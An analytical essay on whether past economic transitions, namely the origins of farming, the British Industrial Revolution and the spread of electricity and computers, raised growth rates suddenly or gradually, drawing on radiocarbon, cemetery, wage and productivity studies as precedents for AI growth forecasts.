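Many researchers see the timing of the independent origins as evidence for an outside trigger. If each of nine regions had been equally likely to start farming at any time in our species' 300,000 years, the chance that all nine would start within the last 12,000 years, or 4% of that time, would be less than one in a trillion. The origins must therefore have had some common cause.

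This calculation overstates the coincidence, because people had lived in most of these regions for far less than 300,000 years. Several of the origins are in the Americas, which people reached perhaps 15,000 years ago. Climate also need not have been the only common cause. People everywhere had inherited skills built up over a long time, and their numbers had probably been rising for tens of thousands of years. A warm period about 125,000 years ago lasted more than ten thousand years and left no sign of farming. A good climate was therefore not enough, though it was probably necessary.

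The claim that farming was compulsory is harder to test. Foragers still occupied most of western North America and Australia when Europeans arrived, although much of that land suits crops. Richerson and colleagues treat these as places where the move to farming was slow, but few observations could contradict a theory that allows delays of ten thousand years.

Researchers also disagree about what led people to start planting in any one place. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) argues for population pressure, while *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions* (2019) argues that people experimented in times of plenty. Early farming seems to have been vulnerable to changes in climate. Borrell, Junno and Barceló (2015), in *Synchronous Environmental and Cultural Change in the Emergence of Agricultural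 Economies*, found a major break in the northern Levant about 10,000 years ago, during a short period of unstable climate.

### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Nobody counted early farmers, so researchers estimate their numbers from what they left behind. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a steady rate after they die, so a laboratory can work out roughly how old a piece of charcoal or bone is. A larger population leaves more charcoal and bones. If archaeologists have thousands of dates from one region, the number that fall in each century is a rough guide to how its population changed.

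Each measurement gives a range of possible years, partly because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied. Researchers add the ranges together to make a curve, then raise the older part to allow for remains that have rotted or washed away. The curve can suggest relative changes, such as a doubling of the population, but it doesn't show how many people there were.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Earlier estimates for Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, gave the same rate within the margin of error. World population estimates that did not use radiocarbon gave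 0.043%. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not speed up long-run growth, and that something common to all humans, such as biology or the global climate, determined the rate.

Australian forager populations also grew by about 0.04% a year over the last 5,000 years, even though their ancestors had arrived tens of thousands of years earlier. This suggests that the growth in Wyoming and Colorado, which people had only recently reached, wasn't simply due to people filling empty land.

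A more serious problem is that the method usually gives every settlement equal weight. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) estimates that a farming settlement held two to eight times as many people as a foraging one. If the curve misses a fourfold rise in settlement size over 3,000 years, it understates growth by about 0.046% a year, which is more than the entire rate that Zahid and colleagues measured. Their result may therefore leave out a large increase in population.

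### More births and more deaths

Cemetery evidence suggests a much sharper change. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 before and after farming, leaving out younger children because their bones often go missing. When women have more children, young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. Bocquet-Appel found that this share of skeletons rose in Europe, and later found the same in other regions. Researchers call the change behind this rise the Neolithic demographic transition, after the period of early farming.

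Downey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 101 European cemeteries, dating each one relative to the arrival of farming in its area. The typical share of young skeletons rose from 16% to 27%. Zahid and colleagues cite an estimate that women had about two more children each.

Researchers cannot work out the death rate from a cemetery's skeletons, though, and they need it to calculate growth. Zahid and colleagues calculated that, at the death rates of recent foragers, 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and 4.15 would produce 0.08%. By the same arithmetic, two extra births per woman would raise growth to roughly 1.5% a year, enough to multiply a population more than a millionfold in a thousand years. Populations grew far less than that, so deaths must soon have risen almost as much as births.

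*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (Wells and Stock, 2020) explains why birth and death rates might both have risen. Farming supplied more energy, and women had children closer together. But farmers also ate a less varied diet and caught more infections in their permanent settlements, and their health was often worse than that of foragers. Economists call an economy Malthusian when extra output supports extra people and living standards stay near subsistence. Early farming is a clear example, since it increased the population but hardly improved how well people lived.

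Downey and colleagues also used radiocarbon dates to estimate population growth in 24 European regions. After farming arrived, the population grew by 0.172% a year for 420 years, then fell by 0.024% a year for 840 years. The initial growth was four times as fast as the rate that Zahid and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible because growth depends on the period measured. Over the full 1,260 years, the population grew by a factor of about 1.7, an average of 0.041% a year. The boom of the first four centuries disappears in an average over a few thousand years, which shows the same slow growth as among foragers in Wyoming.

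### Bursts of growth without farming

If farming caused these booms, they should be missing where nobody farmed. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) examined radiocarbon dates from eight parts of the world and found the booms in all eight.

| Region | Start of the rise (years ago) | Main break in the trend (years ago) | Waves of growth |
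|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 12,000 | 10,440 | 8 |
| Europe | 8,200 | 6,390 | 10 |
| East Asia | 8,000 | 5,700 | 8 |
| South America | 7,200–6,800 | 4,500 | 9 |
| West Africa | 6,600 | 3,900 | 7 |
| North America | 5,100 | 2,700 | 5 |
| South Africa | 4,500 | 2,600 | 8 |
| Australia | 4,300 | 2,300 | 5 |

The waves lasted 365 years on average. In nearly all of them, the growth rate rose as the population grew, then fell as people began to compete for food. Lima and colleagues point out that industrial-era growth followed the same pattern between 1650 and 1970. They think in each case more people produced more inventions, which fed more people. Australia is the most important case here because its people did not farm, though they did change how they hunted and prepared food about 4,200 years ago.

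The resemblance to the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence than it sounds. On any curve that smoothly rises and falls, growth is zero at the bottom of a wave, fastest partway up, and zero again at the top. Lima and colleagues smoothed their data with a 200-year moving average, picked out the stretches of uninterrupted growth, and found that growth sped up and then slowed down. Random variation would look much the same after this treatment. The Australian result is still good evidence that a population can rise substantially without farming, but it does little to show whether inventions drove the rise.

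*Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) raises a more basic doubt about the method. Anthropologists who count living foragers mostly find growth of 1% to 3% a year, and at such rates a hundred people could become billions in under 2,000 years. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Scandinavia, who mostly lived by hunting and gathering in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, show similar growth, interrupted by crashes. In one region the population grew rapidly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, amid complaints of hunger and too little game.

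Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested whether radiocarbon would reveal such swings by simulating a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drawing 5,000 imaginary dates from it, and building the usual curve. The curve did not show the swings, only the long-run average, which followed the number of people the land could support. They concluded that radiocarbon curves measure changes in this limit and usually miss the true growth rate. This makes the figure of 4.11 births per woman unreliable, although births and deaths must still have been nearly equal over the long run. The waves that Lima and colleagues found are longer than the simulated swings, so the test does not rule them out.

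The table compares growth rates from several of these studies, ordered by the length of time they cover. The forager figures come from Tallavaara and Jørgensen's compilation.

| Population | Period covered | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agta foragers, Philippines | 15 years | 1.4% |
| Ache foragers, Paraguay | 40 years | 2% |
| Foragers in northern Wyoming, during growth spurts | centuries | 0.16–0.31% |
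| Early European farmers, during their boom | 420 years | 0.17% |
| Foragers, Kuril Islands | 500 years | 0.2% |
| Foragers, Australia | 5,000 years | 0.04% |
| Foragers, Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04% |

The length of the period measured explains these differences in population growth much better than farming does. Over a few centuries, some forager populations grew at least as fast as those of Europe's first farmers. Comparing a short farming boom with a long-term foraging average will therefore show an acceleration even if none occurred.

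### How a change of level looks like a change of rate

Suppose foragers in some region live at a steady average density of one person per ten square kilometres. Farming then raises the density tenfold over 3,000 years, after which it stays level. The average growth rate depends on which years a researcher chooses.

| Years measured | Change in density | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 years before farming | none | 0% |
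| 3,000 years of rising density | tenfold | 0.077% |
| 3,000 years after the rise | none | 0% |
| The rise and the 3,000 years after it | tenfold | 0.038% |

The third row shows that the faster growth after the adoption of farming was temporary, although the first two rows alone would suggest a lasting change. If growth of 0.077% a year had continued, density would have risen more than 2,000-fold after 10,000 years instead of tenfold. The rate in the last row is almost the same as the one Zahid and colleagues measured, so their slow average is consistent with a large, one-off rise in population.

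*A model of long-term population growth* (Freeman, Gil and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a rise could happen. In a simplified version of the model, a population *p* changes according to d*p*/d*t* = *rp*(1 − *p*/*K*), where *r* is its maximum growth rate and *K* is the number of people the land can support. An invention such as irrigation raises *K*. If *r* is 1% a year and *K* suddenly increases tenfold, growth jumps from zero to 0.9% a year, and the population reaches 90% of the new limit after about 440 years. Growth then approaches zero. A series of smaller inventions would produce a series of smaller bursts, and growth could continue as long as new inventions kept arriving.

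In this model, farming raises the growth rate permanently only if it also makes further inventions more frequent. It might well have done this, since larger populations contain more potential inventors, but a burst of growth after the adoption of farming is not evidence that it did.

### How farmers displaced foragers

Farming spread partly because foragers took it up and partly because farmers moved in. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues, 2025) models three places where farming spread mainly through incoming farmers. In the model, each group grows towards its own limit, contact between them causes extra deaths or departures on both sides, and some foragers become farmers. The researchers adjusted the rates until the model matched the local radiocarbon dates.

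| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 458 | 735 |

These are rough averages based on 58 to 102 dates per region. In Denmark, more than half of the simulations still had foragers at the end of the period. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues assumed that farmers would eventually win, so the model helps show how quickly farmers won but not why. The growth rates for farmers in Iberia and Denmark were too high to come from births alone, which suggests that more farmers kept arriving. On Kyushu, the population growth rate changed about 100 years after rice farming began, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021).

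The crops that spread farthest were not always the most productive. Stevens and colleagues estimate that fifty people needed 30 to 36 hectares to live on millet, including fields left to recover, but only about 8 hectares to live on wet rice. Millet villages ran short of land sooner, so groups split off more often to found new ones. Between 5000 and 3000 BC one millet-growing culture covered about 430,000 square kilometres, while rice-growing cultures on the Yangtze covered between 14,000 and 65,000.

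How sudden farming seemed depended on where people lived. Where farming began, crops improved too slowly for anyone to notice. Foragers elsewhere met farmers who already had domesticated crops and animals, and in parts of Iberia the foragers disappeared within about fourteen generations. Yet farming took about 4,000 years to cross Europe, and its advance paused in Denmark for over a thousand years. Because regions adopted farming at different times, world population rose slowly, even if the change in each region was fairly quick.

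### A large rise in level

In most places where people took up farming, the land eventually supported many times more people, and they rarely went back to foraging for good. The population rose over a few thousand years, which was fast compared with the hundreds of thousands of years before farming but would be very slow compared with any forecast about AI.

The evidence for a lasting rise in the population growth rate is mixed. The population cannot always have grown at 0.04% a year, because projecting that rate back from the billion people alive in 1800 gives only a handful of people about 50,000 years ago, when there were certainly many more. Growth must have been slower for much of the time before the Holocene. But forager populations in Wyoming and Australia also grew faster, so a better climate or the spread of people into new lands may explain the rise as well as farming does.

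Population growth sped up later. A single tenfold rise would have taken the few million foragers of 12,000 years ago to a few tens of millions, far short of a billion. Farmers must have kept finding ways to support more people, with better crops, ploughs, irrigation and larger states. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, accept that early farming populations grew no faster than foraging ones, and write that farming's "explosive potential" is hard to detect until the middle of the Holocene. If farming did raise the growth rate, it did so thousands of years after farming began.

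The best candidate for a threshold is the climate, which changed for reasons unrelated to human ability. Farming is therefore poor evidence that steadily improving skill eventually sets off a sudden change, and better evidence that people can have most of the ability they need for a long time but make little use of it until conditions allow.

Robin Hanson's model treats farming as an era with its own steady doubling time of about 900 years. The doubling time is also about 900 years during the tenfold rise in the example above, which doesn't permanently change the growth rate. A matching doubling time is therefore not enough to distinguish a rise in level from a lasting change in rate. To treat farming as a lasting change, a forecaster needs evidence that growth stayed high after the land had filled up.

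## The Industrial Revolution

Industrialisation clearly raised the rate of economic growth, whereas farming may have raised only the level of population. Economies that industrialised have grown faster than farming economies for about two centuries, which is too long for a one-off rise in level to explain. Historians still disagree about how suddenly growth sped up, and why. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where between about 1760 and 1830 people began to spin cotton by machine, most ironmakers switched from charcoal to coke, and engineers built efficient steam engines.

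### From a sudden break to a gradual one

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. The historian Charles Feinstein later estimated that productivity (the output from a given amount of labour, land and equipment) grew by 0.2% a year before 1800 and by 1.3% a year over the next three decades. If that were right, Britain would be a strong precedent for a sudden acceleration.

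In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley showed that growth had been much slower than earlier researchers had estimated. Deane and Cole had corrected for inflation with an unsuitable price index, and another early estimate gave too much weight to cotton. If cotton makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 10% a year while everything else grows by 1%, total growth is about 1.5%. A researcher who counts cotton as 15% of the economy will get about 2.4%.

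Later work has mostly supported the revision. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, gives these annual growth rates:

| Period | Total output | Output per worker | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1800 | 1.2% | 0.43% | 0.32% |
| 1800–1830 | 1.6% | 0.31% | 0.38% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.3% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

Productivity growth doubled, but this took about two generations. In the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by only 16%. Textiles, metals and machine-making changed the most, but they employed only 13% of workers even in 1851, so their rapid progress had a small effect on national productivity.

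Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, describes a growing number of historians who would drop the term "Industrial Revolution". Population growth is a good reason to keep it. Models of the earlier English economy suggest that wages fell if population grew by more than about 0.5% a year. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13% a year. Crafts calculates that this growth would once have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 12%. The economy had changed a good deal by 1820, but it was supporting many more people, so the change hardly showed in output per person.

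### Separating productivity from plague

Before 1600, wages reveal very little about productivity. Real wages in England rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, mainly because plague had killed so many people that the survivors had far more land each. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, set out to remove this effect. The simplest version of their model is

*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

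where *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and *φ* is a constant. The number *α* measures how much wages fall when more people work the same land.

They estimated *α* from the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and changed the number of workers for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and skipped the 1350s, because a law passed in 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. This gave an *α* of 0.70. At that value, a plague that kills 32% of the population, roughly their estimate for the Black Death, raises wages by about 31% without any change in productivity, so only a rise beyond that counts as productivity growth.

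In 1630 England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, so productivity cannot have grown much in between. After 1630, as the population increased, wages stayed higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages predicted. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600 and positive afterwards. The date is somewhat uncertain. Their simple model gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680, though the more detailed versions point strongly to 1600.

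Estimates of how sharply growth sped up in the nineteenth century depend on what the model includes. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

| Inputs in the model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Doubling time | Growth per decade after 1810 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 4% | 170 years | 19% | 36 years |
| Land, labour and capital | 3% | 230 years | 16% | 43 years |
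| The same, with land becoming less important | 2% | 350 years | 5% | 140 years |

The researchers prefer the last version, in which productivity growth increases two and a half times rather than about fivefold. Even this estimate is rough, with 95% ranges of 1% to 4% for the earlier period and 3% to 8% for the later one. If people worked more days a year after 1600, as some evidence suggests, the estimates become 3% and 6%.

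The model also assumes that growth had a constant average rate within each period and that one change came in 1810. It can therefore show that productivity grew faster after 1810 than before, but not whether growth jumped in that decade or rose gradually over fifty years.

### How land became less important

In the preferred version, *α* falls from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. (The first figure is lower than 0.70 because the model now counts capital, such as buildings and equipment, separately.) If the number of workers and the amount of capital both double while the land stays the same, output per worker falls by 31% with an *α* of 0.54, but by only 18% with an *α* of 0.29. This difference mattered a great deal because England's population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

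Bouscasse and colleagues infer from land rents that production came to depend less on land. After 1760, labour and capital grew very quickly, but rents rose only modestly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, landlords could have charged much more. A model that ignores this change can fit the rise in wages while the population tripled only by assuming that productivity grew much faster. This accounts for most of the difference between 16% and 5% a decade.

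Coal was probably the main reason that land came to matter less. Energy from farm animals, workers and firewood requires land for pasture, crops and forest, but a coal mine takes up little space. Coal supplied 11% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, 79% in 1800 and 92% in 1850. Replacing the coal used in 1800 would have taken about 22 times as much firewood as people burned that year.

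The model may overstate the importance of land. On Crafts's figures, landowners received 22% of national income in 1770 and 8.5% in 1860, a sharp fall, but from a level far below 0.54. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that land's income share can be lower than *α* when labour is a poor substitute for land, but under their own assumption about substitutability the share would still be about 36%. Crafts gives land a much smaller weight and still finds productivity growth of only about 6% to 8% per decade after 1830, so the case for modest productivity growth doesn't depend on how much weight land is given.

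The acceleration in output was still real, but its likely mechanism is different. Once a scarce input stopped limiting production, the British economy could grow faster without people becoming much faster at inventing things. Some economists expect AI to ease the scarcity of labour as coal eased the scarcity of land.

### Steam before 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and popular accounts often credit it with causing the Industrial Revolution. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), Crafts estimated how much steam added to growth. He counted both the extra engines and railways available to each worker and the falling cost of the power and transport they provided. The table shows his later figures for growth and the yearly cost of one horsepower in a textile district such as Manchester, not adjusted for inflation.

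| Period | Added to annual growth in output per worker (percentage points) | Yearly cost of one horsepower at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | £20.40 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | £20.40 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | £13.40 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 | £8.00 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 | £4.00 |

Steam had its largest effect on growth about a century after Watt's invention. In 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied no more power than its waterwheels. A pre-Watt engine burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took a Watt engine 12.5 pounds and a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine 5. Engineers needed better boilers to use high-pressure steam safely, and textile mills could not use it economically until the 1840s. Railways accounted for most of steam's contribution to growth between 1830 and 1850.

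This method can miss indirect benefits, such as inventions that steam made possible. These were probably small before 1850. Crafts notes that inventors had originally designed the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

These estimates seem to conflict with the finding that land began to lose importance after 1760, a change that Bouscasse and colleagues attribute largely to steam power. But people at first burned coal mostly for heat, in homes, kilns and furnaces, so coal could replace firewood, and free the land used to grow it, long before steam engines did much of the country's work.

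### What threshold might Britain have crossed?

Political reform after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is one proposed threshold for Britain's growth. The reform may have helped growth continue, but it probably did not start it. Parliament shared power with the Crown after the revolution, and the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that this made property more secure. But in the simplest model of Bouscasse and colleagues, productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680, and growth barely changed afterwards.

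Other explanations concern how an economy stops being Malthusian, meaning that population growth no longer absorbs any extra output. *Culture and the Great Escape* says this can happen either because population growth stops depending on income or because land becomes less important in production.

Robert Allen's explanation starts from the high wages and cheap coal of eighteenth-century Britain, which let inventors profit from machines that used coal to save labour. Suppose a machine costs £10 a year and does the work of one person. Where a worker earns £12, the owner gains £2 a year by using it, and where a worker earns £7, the owner loses £3. A fairly small difference in wages can therefore determine whether anyone develops the machine. Once engineers have cut its cost to £6 a year, it is profitable at either wage.

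This is a real threshold, similar to the point at which farming became more worthwhile than gathering. Each industry and region passed its own threshold at a different time, which helps explain why steam spread so slowly. Thousands of separate switches to steam can add up to a smooth national trend. In the United States, steam became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s. Even in 1870, almost half of Britain's steam power was in mining and cotton, and farms had hardly any.

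Allen's theory doesn't explain how growth began, though. Britain's high wages and large coal industry came partly from growth in the seventeenth century, so something else must have started that growth. Crawford (2022) argues more broadly that attention to coal and steam obscures a much wider and longer history of improvement.

Joel Mokyr asks instead why invention didn't stop. Earlier societies had made important inventions, but the improvements that followed eventually ran out. He argues that Europeans came to believe they could improve life through systematic knowledge, and that they shared what they learned in ways that helped others build on it. As in a chain reaction, each useful discovery began to lead to at least one more. Patents offer some support for this. Half of the most important British patents granted between 1702 and 1841 date from before 1795, but half of all patents granted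 in that period came after 1823, so many smaller inventions followed the famous ones.

Mokyr's account is the closest of these to what many AI forecasters have in mind, but it is also the hardest to test. Nobody has measured how many discoveries an average discovery prompted in 1650 or 1750, so there is no way to check when that number passed one. Because printing, literacy and interest in science all spread over centuries, the theory could fit growth that began at almost any time in this period.

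Oded Galor's theory has a more exact threshold. In a model he built with David Weil, larger populations produce new technology faster. While progress is slow, parents gain little by educating their children. Once progress passes a certain rate, skills become valuable enough for parents to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Educated workers then speed up progress further, and population growth no longer absorbs the gains. The theory also predicts slow growth in income per person before this point, roughly what Britain had in the eighteenth century.

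But Britain industrialised well before families became smaller. England's population grew by about 10% a decade between 1740 and 1860, and people with higher incomes began to have fewer children only in the late nineteenth century. Galor's mechanism therefore better explains why growth lasted, and why living standards eventually rose so much, than why growth started in Britain.

### Earlier bursts that faded

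The historian Jack Goldstone uses the word "efflorescences" for long periods of prosperity that ended without leading to modern growth. His examples include ancient Greece and Rome, the Islamic golden age, Song China and the Dutch Republic. These cases show that societies often had some of the supposed ingredients of an industrial revolution without industrializing.

Such bursts do not require a threshold. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, slow but steady productivity growth can keep wages high for centuries because population takes a long time to catch up. The logarithm of the long-run wage is *μ*/(*αγ*) plus a constant, where *μ* is productivity growth per decade, *α* measures how strongly a larger population lowers wages, and *γ* measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their preindustrial estimates, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles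 wages, and 6% quadruples them. If productivity then stops growing, wages drift back down over several centuries.

The same formula shows why coal was so useful. With the lower *α* of 1860, growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages about eighteenfold. These figures are rough because the estimate of *γ* is imprecise and, in one version of the model, consistent with zero.

Song China (960–1279) is a useful test of the three explanations. Its ironworkers burned coal, its merchants used paper money and its printers sold books widely. Its population had passed 100 million by about 1100, roughly twenty times that of England in 1600. If a large population and a supply of inventions were enough, China should have industrialised first. Allen's theory fits better, because labour in China was cheap and employers had less reason to replace it with machines. But invaders took northern China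 in 1127 and the Mongols later conquered the rest, so nobody knows whether it would have industrialised in peace.

The Dutch Republic had no such conquest while its growth faded. In the seventeenth century it had the highest incomes in Europe, unusually high literacy, busy publishers and leading scientists. It shared the culture of knowledge that Mokyr describes, yet its economy grew little for most of the eighteenth century. Mokyr could reply that this culture covered much of Europe, and that invention continued in Britain when it slowed in the Netherlands. The Dutch case again fits Allen's theory more easily, since wages were high but most coal had to come from abroad.

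Allen's account therefore fits these two cases best. This is only modest support, because each country lacked one of his two ingredients, and countries differ in so many ways that a defender of any theory with two conditions can usually find one missing. Ingredients were also missing in the ancient Greek and Roman world, where Heron built a simple steam engine and someone made a geared device for calculating the motions of the planets, but neither led to an industrial revolution.

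England had a burst of its own that partly faded. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, divided the record into periods with different trends in output per person, choosing most of the dates by eye:

| Period | Trend growth in output per person per year |
|---|---|
| 1270–1663 | 0.03% |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% |

(Apart from this trend, output per person rose by about a third after the Black Death.) For more than forty years before 1707, growth was nearly as fast as it would be in the nineteenth century. By 1822, output per person was only about 1.4 times its 1707 level, but it would have been 2.6 times that level if growth had continued at the earlier rate. Growth still stayed well above the medieval rate, so someone in 1707 would have been wrong to predict either that the fast growth would continue or that the medieval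 rate would return.

### How much changed in the end

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) compares six long-run measures of human wellbeing and power: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, military strength and the share of people living in democracies. All six began to improve sharply shortly after 1800, and Muehlhauser found no other change of similar size since 1000 BCE. Life expectancy probably varied by about five years before industrialisation, and then rose by about 36 years. The Black Death killed roughly a tenth of the world's people but left no lasting change in these measures.

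Some of the flat lines before 1800 are assumptions. The democracy data begin in 1800, so Muehlhauser set earlier years to zero, and he based the early lines for life expectancy and poverty on historians' general impressions. The figures for energy and military strength come from Morris and cover only the leading regions of East and West. There were no usable long-run data on happiness or social life. Better data would probably change the early fluctuations but not the conclusion, since the later gains were so much larger.

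The size of these gains is not good evidence that the change was sudden. Muehlhauser uses income estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, which never exceed about 200 dollars a year before 1800, in 1990 prices. They reach 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. That implies growth of at least 0.8% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6% in the second half and 2.3% in the twentieth century. Over 90% of the increase since 1800 came after 1900. On a chart of three thousand years, this looks like one sharp turn, but growth kept speeding up for several generations and then compounded for a long time.

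### What people at the time could have seen

Britain held its first census in 1801, and regular figures for national output came only in the twentieth century. Even with modern estimates, people would have struggled to spot the faster growth as it happened. In the model of Crafts and Mills, output per person in a given year typically differed by about 5% from what the trend and recent years predicted. Annual trend growth rose by 0.76 percentage points in 1822, so the extra growth took about seven years to add up to a typical one-year deviation.

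Crafts and Mills also tried a method that lets the trend change gradually instead of on chosen dates. Annual growth varied so much that, even with more than six hundred years of data, none of the differences in trend growth between periods were statistically significant at the usual level. The breaks look much clearer when a researcher already has approximate dates for them.

In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus published his theory that population growth holds down living standards. Most of English history fit the theory, and national figures for output per worker would have provided little evidence against it for another thirty years.

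People in some trades could see the change. Britain had 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820, because mechanical spinning had made yarn plentiful. Then the power loom took over their work, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained. Their weekly pay, which Crafts gives in old pence, rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805 and was back to 75 by 1830. A weaver could have lived through both the boom and the collapse while average output per worker hardly changed.

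Energy use was also an earlier sign than output. The table shows how much energy people in England and Wales got from coal, using figures that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce. The doubling times are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Energy from coal, start to end (petajoules) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1560–1700 | 7 to 84 | 39 years |
| 1700–1750 | 84 to 141 | 67 years |
| 1750–1800 | 141 to 409 | 33 years |
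| 1800–1850 | 409 to 1,689 | 24 years |

Growth in coal use sped up before 1800, decades before growth in output per worker did. But coal use had grown almost as quickly between 1560 and 1700, so someone tracking it could have expected an industrial revolution in 1700. Instead, the growth of coal use slowed for the next fifty years.

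## Electricity and computers, which did not raise the growth rate

Electric power and computers changed most of what people do at home and at work, but output per person in the United States kept growing at about the same rate. They are counterexamples to the idea that a great invention brings a step increase in the growth rate. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because they spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions.

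### A century and a half at 2%

The main evidence is a series for US output per person since about 1870. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, takes it from historical estimates by Robert Barro and José Ursúa up to 1928, and from the US national accounts after that. Growth was faster in some decades than in others, but the series stays close to a line rising 2% a year, a rate at which output per person grows almost twentyfold in 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, the tractor and the semiconductor all arrived during this period, and Jones points out that none of them sped up growth.

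Whether growth sped up depends on which country is measured. Britain was the leading industrial economy for most of the nineteenth century, and Crafts and Mills put its trend growth at about 1% a year from 1822 to 1913. The United States overtook Britain only around 1900, so part of its earlier growth was catching up. A series that followed whichever country was ahead would show growth of about 1% a year in the nineteenth century and 2% in the twentieth. Electricity may therefore have helped raise growth at the frontier, even though the American growth rate stayed steady.

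### How factories took up electric motors

The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883 (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines, and only 3% of American homes had electric light (David, 1990, *The Dynamo & the Computer*).

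In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Replacing the engine saved little in large factories, because big steam engines were already fairly efficient.

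Manufacturers then began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could use a lighter, single-story building and place machines in the order the work required. Workers could also repair or rearrange one section while the rest kept running.

But that usually meant a new building, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked. David adds that architects and engineers had to learn the new designs one site at a time. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, and investment in new factories was high in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

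The table shows growth in output per hour worked in US manufacturing, calculated from an index that Devine reproduces.

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 1.4% |
| 1899–1909 | 1.3% |
| 1909–1919 | 1.1% |
| 1919–1929 | 5.6% |
| 1929–1937 | 2.0% |
| 1937–1948 | 1.6% |
| 1948–1953 | 3.4% |

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups in the 1920s. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of this acceleration. Even that share may be too high, since industries that were already modernising may have bought more motors. Labour had also become expensive, which gave employers a second reason to reorganise. War and then new laws had cut off mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier.

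Over a longer period the surge almost disappears. According to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), US productivity growth averaged 1.43% a year from 1929 to 1966, only slightly more than from 1890 to 1929. These figures cover the whole economy, count both labour and capital, and adjust for their quality.

David and Wright found a weaker surge in Britain than in the United States. British manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost from electrification. Gains varied widely between countries and industries, so the United States in the 1920s may be an unusually favourable example.

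### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had spent heavily on computers, but productivity growth had slowed. According to official figures available in 1998, output per hour in US private business outside farming grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

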